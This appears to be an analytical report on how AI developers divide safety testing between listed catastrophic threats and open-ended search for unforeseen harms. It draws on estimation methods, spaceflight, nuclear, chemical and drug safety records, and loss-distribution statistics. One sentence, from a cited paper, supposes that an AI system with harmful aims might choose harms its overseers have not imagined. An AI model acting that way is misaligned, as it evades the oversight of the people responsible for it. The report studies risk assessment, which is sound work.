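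These results support working on near risks, which are not always the listed ones. For example, the harm that chatbots are already doing to unwell users is nearer than a biological attack that may never happen. Cotton-Barratt also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that work on setting direction should come early and work on particular problems later. This favours exploration, because open-ended search partly sets direction, in that testers learn from it what to test for. The strength of Ord's argument depends on how much time is left to follow that direction.

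### Estimating how much a search has missed

The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next observation in a search will belong to a type not yet seen. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If reviewers sort 500 harmful conversations into types, and 15 of those types appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next harmful conversation will be of a new type is 15/500, or 3 percent.

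This works because a conversation whose type appears only once would have been new to someone who had read all the others. That is true of 15 of the 500 conversations, so it is reasonable to expect about a 3% chance that the next one will be of a new type. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

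The estimate needs a lot of data to have a strong guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates an error bound that holds for any mixture of types if the observations are independent. With 500 observations, the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 23 percentage points either way, so an estimate of 3 percent only guarantees that the true figure is below about 26 percent. With 10,000 observations, the bound falls to about 5 points. Typical errors are much smaller because the bound covers the worst case.

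*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes the estimate as a guide to whether software is ready for release. In simulations of a program with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent after 25 reports, against a true chance of 27.7 percent that the next report would be of an unseen bug. After 100 reports, both were about 0.6 percent. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. With 25 reports, it reached or exceeded the true value in 53 percent of the simulations, so a developer could easily have been too confident.

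The estimate's meaning depends on who is searching. Software engineers often use fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to other software. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a fuzzer's estimate describes what the fuzzer will probably hit next, while an estimate from user reports describes what users will probably meet. Similarly, a team that keeps trying the same tricks on a chatbot could drive its estimate close to zero and learn little about what a terrorist or a lonely teenager would find. The data must also record every encounter, because a curated catalogue that lists each kind of harm exactly once would give an estimate of 100 percent however complete it was.

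The estimate also depends on how finely types are distinguished. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), very fine distinctions made nearly every item a new type, so the estimate stayed near 1. Reviewers who call each delusional conversation a new type of harm will always seem to have just begun their search. False alarms also inflate the estimate because it counts invalid finds along with valid ones, as *NOVA* (2026) notes.

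The estimate's most important limit for dividing effort is that it does not measure severity. An unseen 3 percent could consist of new kinds of insult, or it could include a workable method for poisoning a city's water. The expected harm from unseen types is their total probability times their average harm. Good-Turing estimates only the total probability, not the average harm or the probability of any particular unseen type. If a few huge losses make up most of the total harm, a search may still have missed most of it even after the estimate has fallen to 0.1 percent.

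The method is more useful for estimating a than H. If the rate of new types has fallen from 20 percent to 1 percent, more searching of the same kind will probably find little, and the team should try other methods or other users. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) reports that the standard formula for predicting how many new types a larger sample will contain performs well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that. Searchers who change their methods as they learn also bias the estimates. Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which applied these estimation methods to fuzzing, found that this bias was large early in a campaign and shrank as discoveries slowed. An AI company's search for new harms would probably be in its early stage most of the time, because each new model changes what there is to find.

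### Writing scenarios for harms nobody has seen

Sampling can't reveal a catastrophe that has never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose writing detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and asking insurance experts to put numbers on them. They divide catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Each round of writing moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

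Their model for the procedure is a US government request asking each insurer to estimate its losses from a hypothetical car bomb in central Atlanta. The request specifies the street corner, the hour, 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. This detail gives insurers something they can price, which a general warning about radiological terrorism would not.

Carpenter and colleagues describe losses with a jump process, in which ordinary costs drift up and down a little and an occasional catastrophe causes a sudden large loss, or jump. For each kind of event, multiplying the average number of jumps per year by their average size gives the expected loss per year. Analysts can take both numbers from the record for observed events, while the insurance experts estimate them for imagined events.

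The sum of the observed and imagined losses is called the process-knowable risk estimate. In an invented example, AI incidents costing $2 billion on average have happened once every five years, so the expected loss is $0.4 billion a year. The experts then judge that an imagined attack has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, which adds $1 billion a year and brings the estimate to $1.4 billion. An analyst who used only the record would estimate $0.4 billion. If that analyst had a 20 percent chance of thinking of the attack without a formal exercise, their estimate would be $0.8 billion too low on average.

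The paper's first results generalise this example, showing that an analyst who does not speculate underestimates both the average loss and how much losses vary. If such analysts gradually become better at noticing threats on their own, formal speculation is most valuable in its early rounds. These results follow almost directly from the model's choice to measure error against the speculators' own estimate instead of the truth. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the experts' errors about the size of losses average out to zero. If the experts in the example had exaggerated the yearly chance of the attack tenfold, the true total would be $0.5 billion, and the analyst who ignored the attack would be closer to it than the one who speculated.

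Carpenter and colleagues address this problem in a section on excessive anxiety, where an inflated estimate might lead a regulator to ban or delay a useful AI system. They propose separating the people who write the stories from the people who judge the odds, so that a frightening story can still receive a very low probability. That is sensible, but it works only if the judges are good at estimating the odds of events that have never happened, which is an untested assumption in the model.

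Their main proposition shows that, for each kind of risk, there is a best policy in which an agency writes scenarios up to some round and then stops. It does not identify the round, and the proof allows for the possibility that the agency should never stop. In practice, another round is worthwhile if it costs no more than the value of the better estimates, new ways to reduce harm and extra flexibility it brings, which is the equal-return idea in another form.

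To apply the rule, Carpenter and colleagues have to assume how much each scenario costs to write. In one version, every scenario costs the same. In another, the cost is ln(1 + H), where H now means the number of events in the story and ln is the natural logarithm. A story with 10 events then costs about 2.4 units and one with 20 costs about 3.0, so doubling the detail raises the cost by only about a quarter, which makes detailed stories look inexpensive. They chose the formula for simplicity and acknowledge that costs could instead rise steeply as events in a story begin to interact. Without data on what such scenarios cost, the formula can't justify any particular budget.

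Other assumptions limit how far the model applies to AI. It assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, so one attack never makes the next more likely, although Carpenter and colleagues accept that attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness. It also assumes that the average loss is finite. The method deliberately leaves out harm that builds up slowly, so it would miss many of the harms that OpenAI's tracking conditions exclude. Carpenter and colleagues also suggest that an AI system with harmful aims might prefer whatever its overseers have not imagined, in which case publishing the scenarios could make them less useful.

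The model includes unimagined events as a fixed remainder, which it does not estimate. Yet Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the next scenario depends heavily on how bad the next unimagined catastrophe is likely to be. An agency has to guess that severity before it can decide whether to keep looking.

### The numbers that no model supplies

All of these methods need someone to provide H and a, and there is no good way to do that for harms nobody has named. Search theory shows how much a wrong guess can matter. In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability of a uniformly optimal search plan* (2026), Hong considers a searcher who thinks a target is twice as likely to be in one place as in another, when the target is in fact in the likelier place. With a budget of 2 units, the best plan by the searcher's odds has a 74 percent chance of finding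 the target. A plan that puts more effort into the likelier place has an 82 percent chance, although the searcher would have rated it slightly worse. The best plan would put all the effort into the right place, but choosing it would require already knowing where the target is.

More encouragingly, Hong also proves that the plan that looks best to the searcher will almost certainly find the target if the search goes on long enough, provided the searcher gave the target's true location some probability at the start. Developers that plan only for named threats do not meet this condition for unnamed ones. They could meet it by reserving some effort for harms they can't describe, but they would still have to guess how much harm that reserve covers.

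Search productivity is just as hard to estimate. Hong assumes that searchers know how well their equipment works, from physics or from repeated trials. A navy can test its sonar by sinking a dummy submarine and counting how often the sonar finds it, but nobody can count how many unnamed harms an open-ended search has missed.

A developer can still calculate how large the unlisted harm would have to be before exploration deserved any effort. In the illustration with a budget of 5, the threshold is 74 units if exploration has a productivity of 0.05, and 7.4 units if its productivity is 0.5. Known threats account for 90 units.

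## What other technologies show about unanticipated harm

Nobody can count the harms that an AI developer's list leaves out, but people have built rockets, reactors, drugs and chemical plants for long enough to compare the harms they expected with those that occurred. Supporters of exploration, who say that the worst harms of such technologies took everyone by surprise, are combining two situations that call for different work. Only a search could have found a harm that nobody had described. When someone had described the harm and those in charge did nothing, a search would have told them only what they could already have read.

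### Sorting eight well-known harms

Past harms can be sorted into four groups by how people regarded them before they grew large. A harm was undescribed if no one had described it. It was an unheeded warning if someone had described it but those in charge didn't treat the danger as real. If those in charge did treat it as real, the harm was underrated if they estimated its size far too low, and foreseen if they got it about right.

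| Case | First warning | When those in charge accepted it | Size of the harm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspectors | 1931 for the first British dust rules, decades later for bans | More than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide | Unheeded warning |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s, American public health scientists | 1970s in the United States | Lower intelligence in generations of children, and deaths from heart disease | Unheeded warning |
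| CFCs and the ozone layer | 1974 | 1987, with an international treaty | Mostly averted | Undescribed until 1974 |
| Thalidomide | 1961 | 1961 | More than 10,000 children born with severe defects | Undescribed |
| Three Mile Island | 1978, memos inside the reactor's manufacturer | 1979 | A partly melted reactor core, little radiation released | Unheeded warning |
| Space Shuttle losses | Engineers' reports before each accident | 1986 and 2003 | 14 deaths | Underrated |
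| 2008 financial crisis | 2005 or earlier | 2008 | Trillions of dollars in lost output | Underrated |
| Covid-19 | Decades of pandemic warnings | Early 2020 | Millions of deaths | Foreseen |

The cases with the highest death tolls are asbestos, leaded petrol and covid-19, and people had warned of all three. On this evidence, it is wrong to claim that nobody had described the largest harms before they occurred. A weaker claim still holds, which is that the people able to prevent a harm were often not working on it.

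Some of the labels are debatable. Britain's first National Risk Register, in 2008, allowed for 50,000 to 750,000 extra deaths in a flu pandemic. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, so by that measure it was foreseen. But the planners had flu in mind, and a later edition of the register put the likely toll from a new infectious disease at no more than about a hundred deaths, so someone who sorts by virus would call covid-19 badly underrated. As with counting types of harmful conversation, the answer depends on how finely people divide the categories.

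An unknown threat can also become a known one over time. Manufacturers put CFCs into refrigerators from the 1930s and later into spray cans, and for four decades nobody described any threat to the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift upward and release chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), citing the UN's environment programme, puts the benefit of acting at 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract avoided.

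CFCs are the best single case for exploration. Molina and Rowland asked where the gases went, without any reported injuries or list of suspected hazards to guide them, and their answer came early enough to avert most of the damage. But they were academics, not employees of a CFC manufacturer, and the gases had been on sale for some forty years. Anyone deciding what to test before a launch is in the position of the 1930s manufacturers, who had no particular reason to look at the upper atmosphere.

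### Predicted and actual failure rates

Measuring how much risk an ordinary safety analysis misses requires comparing predictions with results across a whole class of machines, because famous cases can't show it. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, attempted this comparison for NASA. It examines probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the ways a system could fail, estimate the probability of each and add up the probabilities. The total is too low if the analysts miss a possible failure or underestimate its probability.

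The Space Shuttle is the most detailed example. In 1982 a contractor used engineering judgment to estimate the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later another analyst, who relied more on failure data, estimated it at about 1 in 35. NASA's first in-house assessment, in 1995, gave 1 in 131, and an unpublished one three years later gave 1 in 234. After the programme had lost two crews, NASA analysts used their most complete model to estimate what the risk had been at each launch, and got about 1 in 12 for the first flight.

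Benjamin and colleagues then removed from that model what engineers had learned from the two accidents, to estimate what a careful analysis would have predicted beforehand. The real risk was about five times the predicted risk just before the Challenger accident of 1986, and about three times before the Columbia accident of 2003.

The risk of losing a shuttle crew did not fall steadily, either. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40 percent. Then NASA followed a workplace safety directive and stopped using Freon, a CFC, to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank. The change removed one hazard but worsened another that engineers already knew about. More debris began hitting the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80 percent.

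Benjamin and colleagues compared early launches with the full record of nineteen launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Of 75 early launches, 21 failed, or 28 percent, compared with about 7 percent of all 3,665 launches. The gap varied with how each rocket was developed. Soviet engineers developed the Soyuz family under extreme time pressure, and its early risk was about ten times what the known causes accounted for. For the American Atlas, the ratio was about three. Delta's builders started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Delta's early failures were roughly what the known causes would predict.

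Nuclear power gives a similar figure from much less data. The first full risk assessment of reactors, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three such accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, about four times the predicted rate. Of the three, Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. The 1975 study had not allowed for the poor instruments in Three Mile Island's control room, and risk analysts at the time did not model the kind of actions the operators took at Chernobyl.

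Three accidents are a very small sample. Even if the 1975 study's prediction had been exactly right, with 0.75 accidents expected, there would have been about a 4 percent chance of three or more. The study covered American reactors, but Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no American equivalent.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that in a complex new system, the risk from unknown and underappreciated causes is typically about four times the risk from known ones, so an analysis before first use captures perhaps a fifth of the real chance of failure. Their estimates of that share range from about a tenth to about a half. The gap is larger when the technology is new, when its parts interact in complicated ways, and above all when managers are under pressure to meet a schedule, conditions that fit frontier AI development rather well.

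A supporter of exploration could put the fourfold ratio directly into the allocation model. If known threats account for 20 units of harm and everything else for 80, with a productivity of 0.5 for both kinds of work and a budget of 10, exploration would get 6.4 units of effort and known threats 3.6. Exploration got 2.8 in the earlier example, where known threats accounted for 90 units of harm and everything else for 10.

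The NASA work on "unknown and underappreciated" risks supports broader and deeper testing within the cyber, biological and autonomy categories of AI risk much more than it supports a search for new categories. Unknown and underappreciated risks are different, and Benjamin and colleagues classify both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had come back safely. The remedy would have been more work on known problems. Everyone involved in crewed spaceflight already considered losing the crew a top concern, but they were surprised by how it happened.

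The method also has weaknesses. The "real" Shuttle risk comes from a model, and one of the study's authors supplied the figures for what people would have believed without the accidents. Most of the rocket programmes had no formal risk assessment, so the split between known and unknown causes is an inference from how fast the failure rate fell. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the early failure rate in other ways gives significantly different answers.

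Across the Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz, the chance of losing a rocket halved about every 40 flights. The proposed explanation is that engineers removed each hidden cause of failure after it had led to a loss. This makes the fall in risk less reassuring for AI, because a developer can learn that way from an AI system's small failures, but nobody would accept learning that way from a biological attack.

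One part of the study supports concentrating effort on known threats. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, which also protected crews against damage from micrometeoroids. After Three Mile Island, operators got better control rooms, which help in almost any emergency. Work on a known risk can reduce unknown ones, as Karnofsky argued for the security of model weights. Benjamin and colleagues add that the fix must be general. A fix aimed at one accident sequence protects against little else. By that standard, a filter that blocks questions about one family of pathogens probably does little against other threats.

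### Chemical plants and the trouble with lists

Rocket engineers try to think of every failure, but American chemical regulators drew up a list, which is closer to what AI developers do. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a pesticide plant released about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas, the regulators wrote rules for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. To choose which unstable chemicals to cover, the workplace safety agency OSHA picked those rated 3 or 4 on an existing fire-safety list with a scale of 0 to 4, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002).

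The board, which investigates chemical accidents, then reviewed 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled reactions between 1980 and 2001 to see how the rules had performed. ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, reported that 48 of these accidents killed 108 people in total, and that more than half of the 167 involved chemicals the federal process safety rules didn't cover.

The board thought the list was the wrong kind of tool because whether a substance reacts dangerously depends on temperature, pressure, quantity, concentration and what else is in the tank. A chemical that is harmless in a drum can explode in a reactor, so no list of names can capture the hazard. The board wanted regulators to look at combinations of chemicals and conditions. The harm from an AI capability also depends partly on how it is used. A model's skill at writing persuasive text does different amounts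 of damage in a homework tool and in a companion app for lonely people.

According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *2-year staff investigation points to gaps in OSHA and industry standards*, much of the information about the missing chemicals' reactivity was already in the technical literature, but companies made too little use of it. The plants therefore needed to act on hazards that were unlisted but already described, rather than search for new ones. The board's finding did not lead to a complete list. TheBigRedGuide, a fire-industry publication, reports that a fatal explosion in 2020 at a company called Optima Belle involved a chlorine compound that neither set of federal rules covered, and that the board said coverage could have prevented the explosion.

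The finding that more than half of accidents involved unlisted chemicals is weaker evidence against the list than it seems. The great majority of chemicals are unlisted, so a sensible list of the worst ones could still leave out half of all accidents. The rules may also have prevented accidents with listed chemicals, which would raise the unlisted share of those that remained. The study includes no count of prevented accidents and no comparison of how much listed and unlisted chemicals were in use.

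In 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, and in 2005 a cloud of fuel vapour exploded at the Buncefield oil depot in England. *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters* (Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues, 2012) found that the techniques used to identify hazards for the safety reports had missed both scenarios. The analysts had recorded what they regarded as the worst case, and the actual accidents fell outside it. A follow-up, *Atypical Accident Scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Oien and colleagues, 2013), adds that the literature already described several similar accidents.

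These two papers don't show what share of all plant accidents followed a scenario missing from the site's own hazard analysis, because they cover only accidents that the analysis had missed. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009), by an investigator at the Chemical Safety Board, doesn't show this either, since it describes examples of missed hazards without counting them. The closest available figure comes from *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017), which estimates that most such analyses address less than 10 percent of the hazards that arise during start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. Tew and Bridges are consultants at a firm that helps companies do better analyses, so their figure deserves some caution. But it fits the other evidence that analysts concentrate on normal operation and miss hazards outside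 it.

### New drugs

Drug regulation offers better data, because researchers can follow every product approved in a given period, including those that never caused trouble. Nicholas Downing and colleagues did this for all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32 percent had at least one later safety event over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The 123 events included 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and 59 official safety communications. Half of the affected drugs had their first event within about 4.2 years of approval, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

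The reason is mostly arithmetic. The Hospitalist, a medical news site, notes that most of the trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 5,000. In a trial that gives it to 1,000 people, the chance of seeing no case at all is

(1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.82

or 82 percent. If a million people then take the drug, about 200 of them will suffer liver failure. Nobody needs to have made a mistake. The harm is simply too rare for the test, and a harm that takes two years to develop will escape a six-month trial whatever its frequency.

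Drug trials are relevant to the AI dispute because they already include a good deal of open-ended search. Trial staff record any illness that patients report, expected or not, yet trials still miss harms in about a third of drugs. Searching harder before release would catch some of these harms, but finding rare or slow ones requires watching large numbers of users afterwards. The drug study therefore favours monitoring over a longer search before launch.

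The study doesn't show that the missed harms were large. Only 3 of the 123 safety events led to a withdrawal, and regulators judged the other drugs worth keeping on the market with a warning. Some of the warnings may also have concerned side effects that doctors already suspected. Drugs approved close to the regulator's deadline had more safety events than others. This association matches NASA's experience of schedule pressure, but it doesn't establish that the deadlines caused the additional events.

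### Warnings that turned out to be false

A search for new harms produces false alarms as well as discoveries, and acting on a false alarm costs money and sometimes leads to deaths. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes mainly about hazards that people acted on too late. Its chapter on false alarms is often cited for the view that they are rare.

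Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that critics had called overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met this standard: saccharin, food irradiation, a 1971 decision to plant extra corn for fear of a crop disease, and the 1976 American swine flu vaccinations. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence was still unsettled for about another third.

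The result does not mean that 84 of the 88 warnings came true. Hansen and Tickner classed the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as an "unregulated alarm" because no government restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no link, so it was a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Researchers spent years investigating it, and frightened parents left their children unvaccinated. Alarms like this are a drawback to weigh when deciding how much time to spend looking for new harms.

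Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made a more basic criticism of the journal article the chapter is based on. He argued that its criteria count highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. His point is good, but accepting it would mainly move cases from "real" to "unsettled", and it doesn't show that many were false.

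The swine flu case shows that the response to a false alarm can still be defensible. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain resembling the flu of 1918, and one died. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people got the vaccine, which caused some deaths, and the epidemic never came.

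The previous flu pandemic, in 1968, had cost the United States $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, and leaving aside deaths from the disease or the vaccine, the programme was worth its budget if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 percent. Officials had some reason to think it was higher. Their error was to skip the cheaper option of making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. One member of the advisory committee suggested this, but the minutes show no real discussion of it. A developer that finds a possible new harm faces a similar choice, and can often prepare a safeguard without delaying a release.

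### From past technologies to AI

People who tell these stories usually choose them because something went badly wrong, so technologies that never caused unexpected harm are rarely included. The European Environment Agency says its project illustrates how damaging it can be to neglect precaution. The first volume's editors invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Supporters of exploration can reply that the drug study covers every approval in a decade and the rocket data include many successful launches, and that surprises were common in both.

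Even a complete sample of past disasters would overrepresent unlisted threats, because people prevent the harms they expect. Take the 90 units of known harm and 10 of unlisted harm from the allocation model, and suppose that safety work removes nine-tenths of the known harm and none of the unlisted. Then 9 units of known harm and 10 of unlisted harm occur. A historian who estimated the unlisted share directly from these disasters would put it at more than half, though it was only 10 percent of the original danger.

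Those who favor searching for new threats can strongly reply that further effort can only reduce the harm that remains, and in that example slightly more of it is unlisted. History then overstates how much danger is unlisted at the start, but it may describe fairly well what is left once the obvious work is done. The reply holds for AI only if testing has already removed much of the harm from known threats.

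Hindsight creates a different distortion, because after most disasters investigators can find a memo that predicted what happened. In 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident, operators at a similar plant in Ohio made much the same error, and an engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos warning that it could lead to something worse. The table therefore lists the accident as an unheeded warning. But the manufacturer's staff wrote many memos, and nobody has counted how many described dangers that came to nothing. The agency tried to limit this problem in its first volume by telling contributors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", as edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reported, but that is hard for a writer who knows the outcome.

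Hindsight weakens the case for searching for new threats, because it turns up ignored warnings of harms that seemed to have gone undescribed. Supporters of the search can fairly reply that a warning lost among a thousand others was of little use, and that picking out the serious ones is part of the work they want to fund. This is a good argument for paying people to sort warnings, but a weaker one for open-ended testing, which would produce more warnings to sort.

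These studies also count events without weighting them by harm, so a minor event and a disaster count equally in figures such as "a third of drugs" and "more than half of accidents." The 108 deaths in the Chemical Safety Board's study occurred over two decades, while the gas at Bhopal killed thousands of people in one accident, and the plant's owners knew that gas was deadly. If large accidents cause most of the harm, a list that covers the worst substances could prevent most of the harm while missing most of the accidents. This objection doesn't apply to the rocket and reactor studies, because every failure they count is severe. But as the Shuttle showed, the surprises there were mostly new or underrated causes of an outcome that everyone already feared.

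Ignored warnings are the hardest cases for people who favour searching for new threats. Asbestos and leaded petrol did enormous damage for decades after people had described the danger, and more searching would not obviously have helped. In its second volume, the European Environment Agency recalls its earlier judgment that a lack of political will "seems to be an even more important factor" in these histories than a lack of trustworthy information. On that reading, the money should go to acting on known dangers.

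However, that conclusion doesn't favour concentrating on today's list, because a harm can be well described and still unlisted, as the reactive chemicals were. In the 1920s, critics of leaded petrol had a plausible mechanism and cases of poisoned factory workers. They had no measurements of what small doses did to the general population, and nobody in charge had an interest in making them. The manufacturers took the lack of such evidence as a sign of safety. For AI, the equivalent of the missing study would be targeted testing for harms that critics have already described but frameworks leave out, such as the effect of chatbots on unwell users. Such testing falls between work on listed threats and open-ended search, and it takes less effort than open-ended search because the testers know what they are looking for.

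People who favor concentrating on known threats have another reason to discount the classic surprises, because many developed slowly and were eventually fixed. Governments phased out CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering. Countries took lead out of petrol, and the lead in people's blood fell. If unlisted harms usually leave that much time to respond, OpenAI has good reason to track only harms that are instantaneous or irremediable.

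Stopping the cause of a harm does not undo the damage. Children who grew up breathing lead did not regain the intelligence they lost, and asbestos disease can take decades to appear, so people were still dying long after the exposure stopped. Thalidomide was on sale for only about four years, but the birth defects it caused were permanent. Even the ozone treaty, which was about as successful as such efforts can be, came thirteen years after the first warning, and it depended on two chemists investigating when nothing seemed wrong.

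## How severe the known threats are thought to be

The argument for concentrating on known AI threats holds only if a few large events cause most of the harm, as may be true of chemical accidents, and if those events are biological or chemical attacks, cyberattacks or losses of control. Loss records from other fields are the best guide to how harm is distributed across events. There is little evidence besides expert opinion on how it is distributed across kinds of AI risk.

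### How the tail index works

Losses of many kinds roughly follow a Pareto distribution once they are above some minimum size. If the minimum is m, the chance that a loss is larger than x is

(m/x)^α

where α is the tail index, which measures how fast large losses become rarer. If α is 2, 1 loss in 100 is more than ten times the minimum. If α is 1.1, about 1 in 13 is. As long as α is above 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, and the largest 1 percent of events account for 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of all loss:

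| Tail index | Average loss, as a multiple of the minimum | Share of all loss from the largest 1 percent of events |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.4 | 3.5 | 27% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% |
| 1 or lower | No finite average | Depends on the largest possible loss |

A safety team that worked only on the largest 1 percent of events would be working on one-tenth of the harm if the index were 2, and two-thirds of it if the index were 1.1.

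When the index is 1 or below, the formula gives an infinite average. Real losses can't be infinite, because there are only so many people and so much wealth, so the average depends mostly on the ceiling the analyst chooses, which is a guess about events nobody has seen. Suppose the smallest loss that counts is $1 million and the index is 0.65. If no loss can exceed $100 billion, the average is about $160 million. If the ceiling is $1 trillion, the average is about $360 million.

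### Epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about two-fifths of all the deaths.

Their estimate for the largest epidemics corresponds to a tail index of about 0.62, which implies an infinite average unless deaths are capped, so they capped them at the world's population. With that cap, they estimated that epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million in the historical data. Averaging past epidemics would therefore underestimate the expected deaths. The index is uncertain, and values from about 0.4 to 1.7 lie within two standard errors.

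Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits about equally well. A log-normal has a finite average, so the more extreme result is uncertain. Corral also found large gaps in the data. The only epidemic listed between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death, probably mainly because records of others were lost.

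The choice of curve matters less for dividing safety effort than for statistics, because on either curve, someone who wants to reduce deaths from epidemics should worry mainly about the very largest ones. With Corral's fitted log-normal, and deaths again capped at the world's population, the largest 1 percent of epidemics would still account for roughly four-fifths of expected deaths.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate dataset covering four centuries. It finds that epidemics become only slowly rarer as they become more intense, but that their overall rate varies widely over time. It puts the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu at between 0.27 and 1.75 percent, depending on the period since 1600. The team's estimate for a pandemic with an impact like covid-19's is about 2 percent a year, according to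 Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*.

These estimates describe natural outbreaks. They show that a disease can kill tens of millions of people, which is the strongest part of the case for giving biological threats so much attention. They don't show how often anyone would release a pathogen on purpose, or how much AI would help them do it.

### Terrorist attacks and cyber losses

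Deaths from terrorism are less concentrated in the largest events. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset, 2009) gives an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.2 for how often attacks of a given size occur, among those that killed at least ten people. The tail index is one lower, about 1.4.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied attacks worldwide since 1968 and found that the frequencies of large and small attacks follow one curve, although many people treat the worst attacks as different in kind. If that curve continued indefinitely with an index of 1.4, attacks that killed more than a million people would account for only about 1 percent of expected deaths from such attacks. Because the index is uncertain, this figure ranges from about 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

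The death toll of an AI-assisted biological attack could follow the pattern of bombs and guns or that of natural epidemics. In the first case, attacks large enough to count as catastrophes would add little to the expected harm. In the second, one attack could kill more people than all the terrorists in the data have killed. The argument that biological weapons dominate the expected harm therefore depends on contagion. It doesn't extend to chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person, although frameworks usually group them with biological weapons.

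*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, citing Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020). With indices that low, a few giant incidents can dominate total losses, which gives some support to Karnofsky's decision to list cyber despite his doubts about very high damages.

The figure covers several different problems, though. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that the size of the tail varied widely between types of incident. The three types with the highest average losses were faulty configuration of computer systems, unauthorised collection of private data, and incidents in industrial control systems. The first two are not attacks by hackers, and testing whether an AI model can break into networks would not help a developer predict how often companies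 will misconfigure the systems they build with it.

### Why the records can't fix the index for AI

Estimating a tail index for AI-caused catastrophes would require data from several such events. The standard error of the usual estimate is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of events in the tail. With five catastrophes and a true index of 1.1, the standard error would be about 0.5. That is barely small enough to distinguish an index of 1.1, where the largest 1 percent of events do two-thirds of the harm, from an index of 2, where they do a tenth.

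Data on bank losses show how hard this is even with an established record. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* describes a 2004 analysis of operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed systems, in eight lines of banking. The estimated indices ran from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two were significantly below 1 at the usual confidence level.

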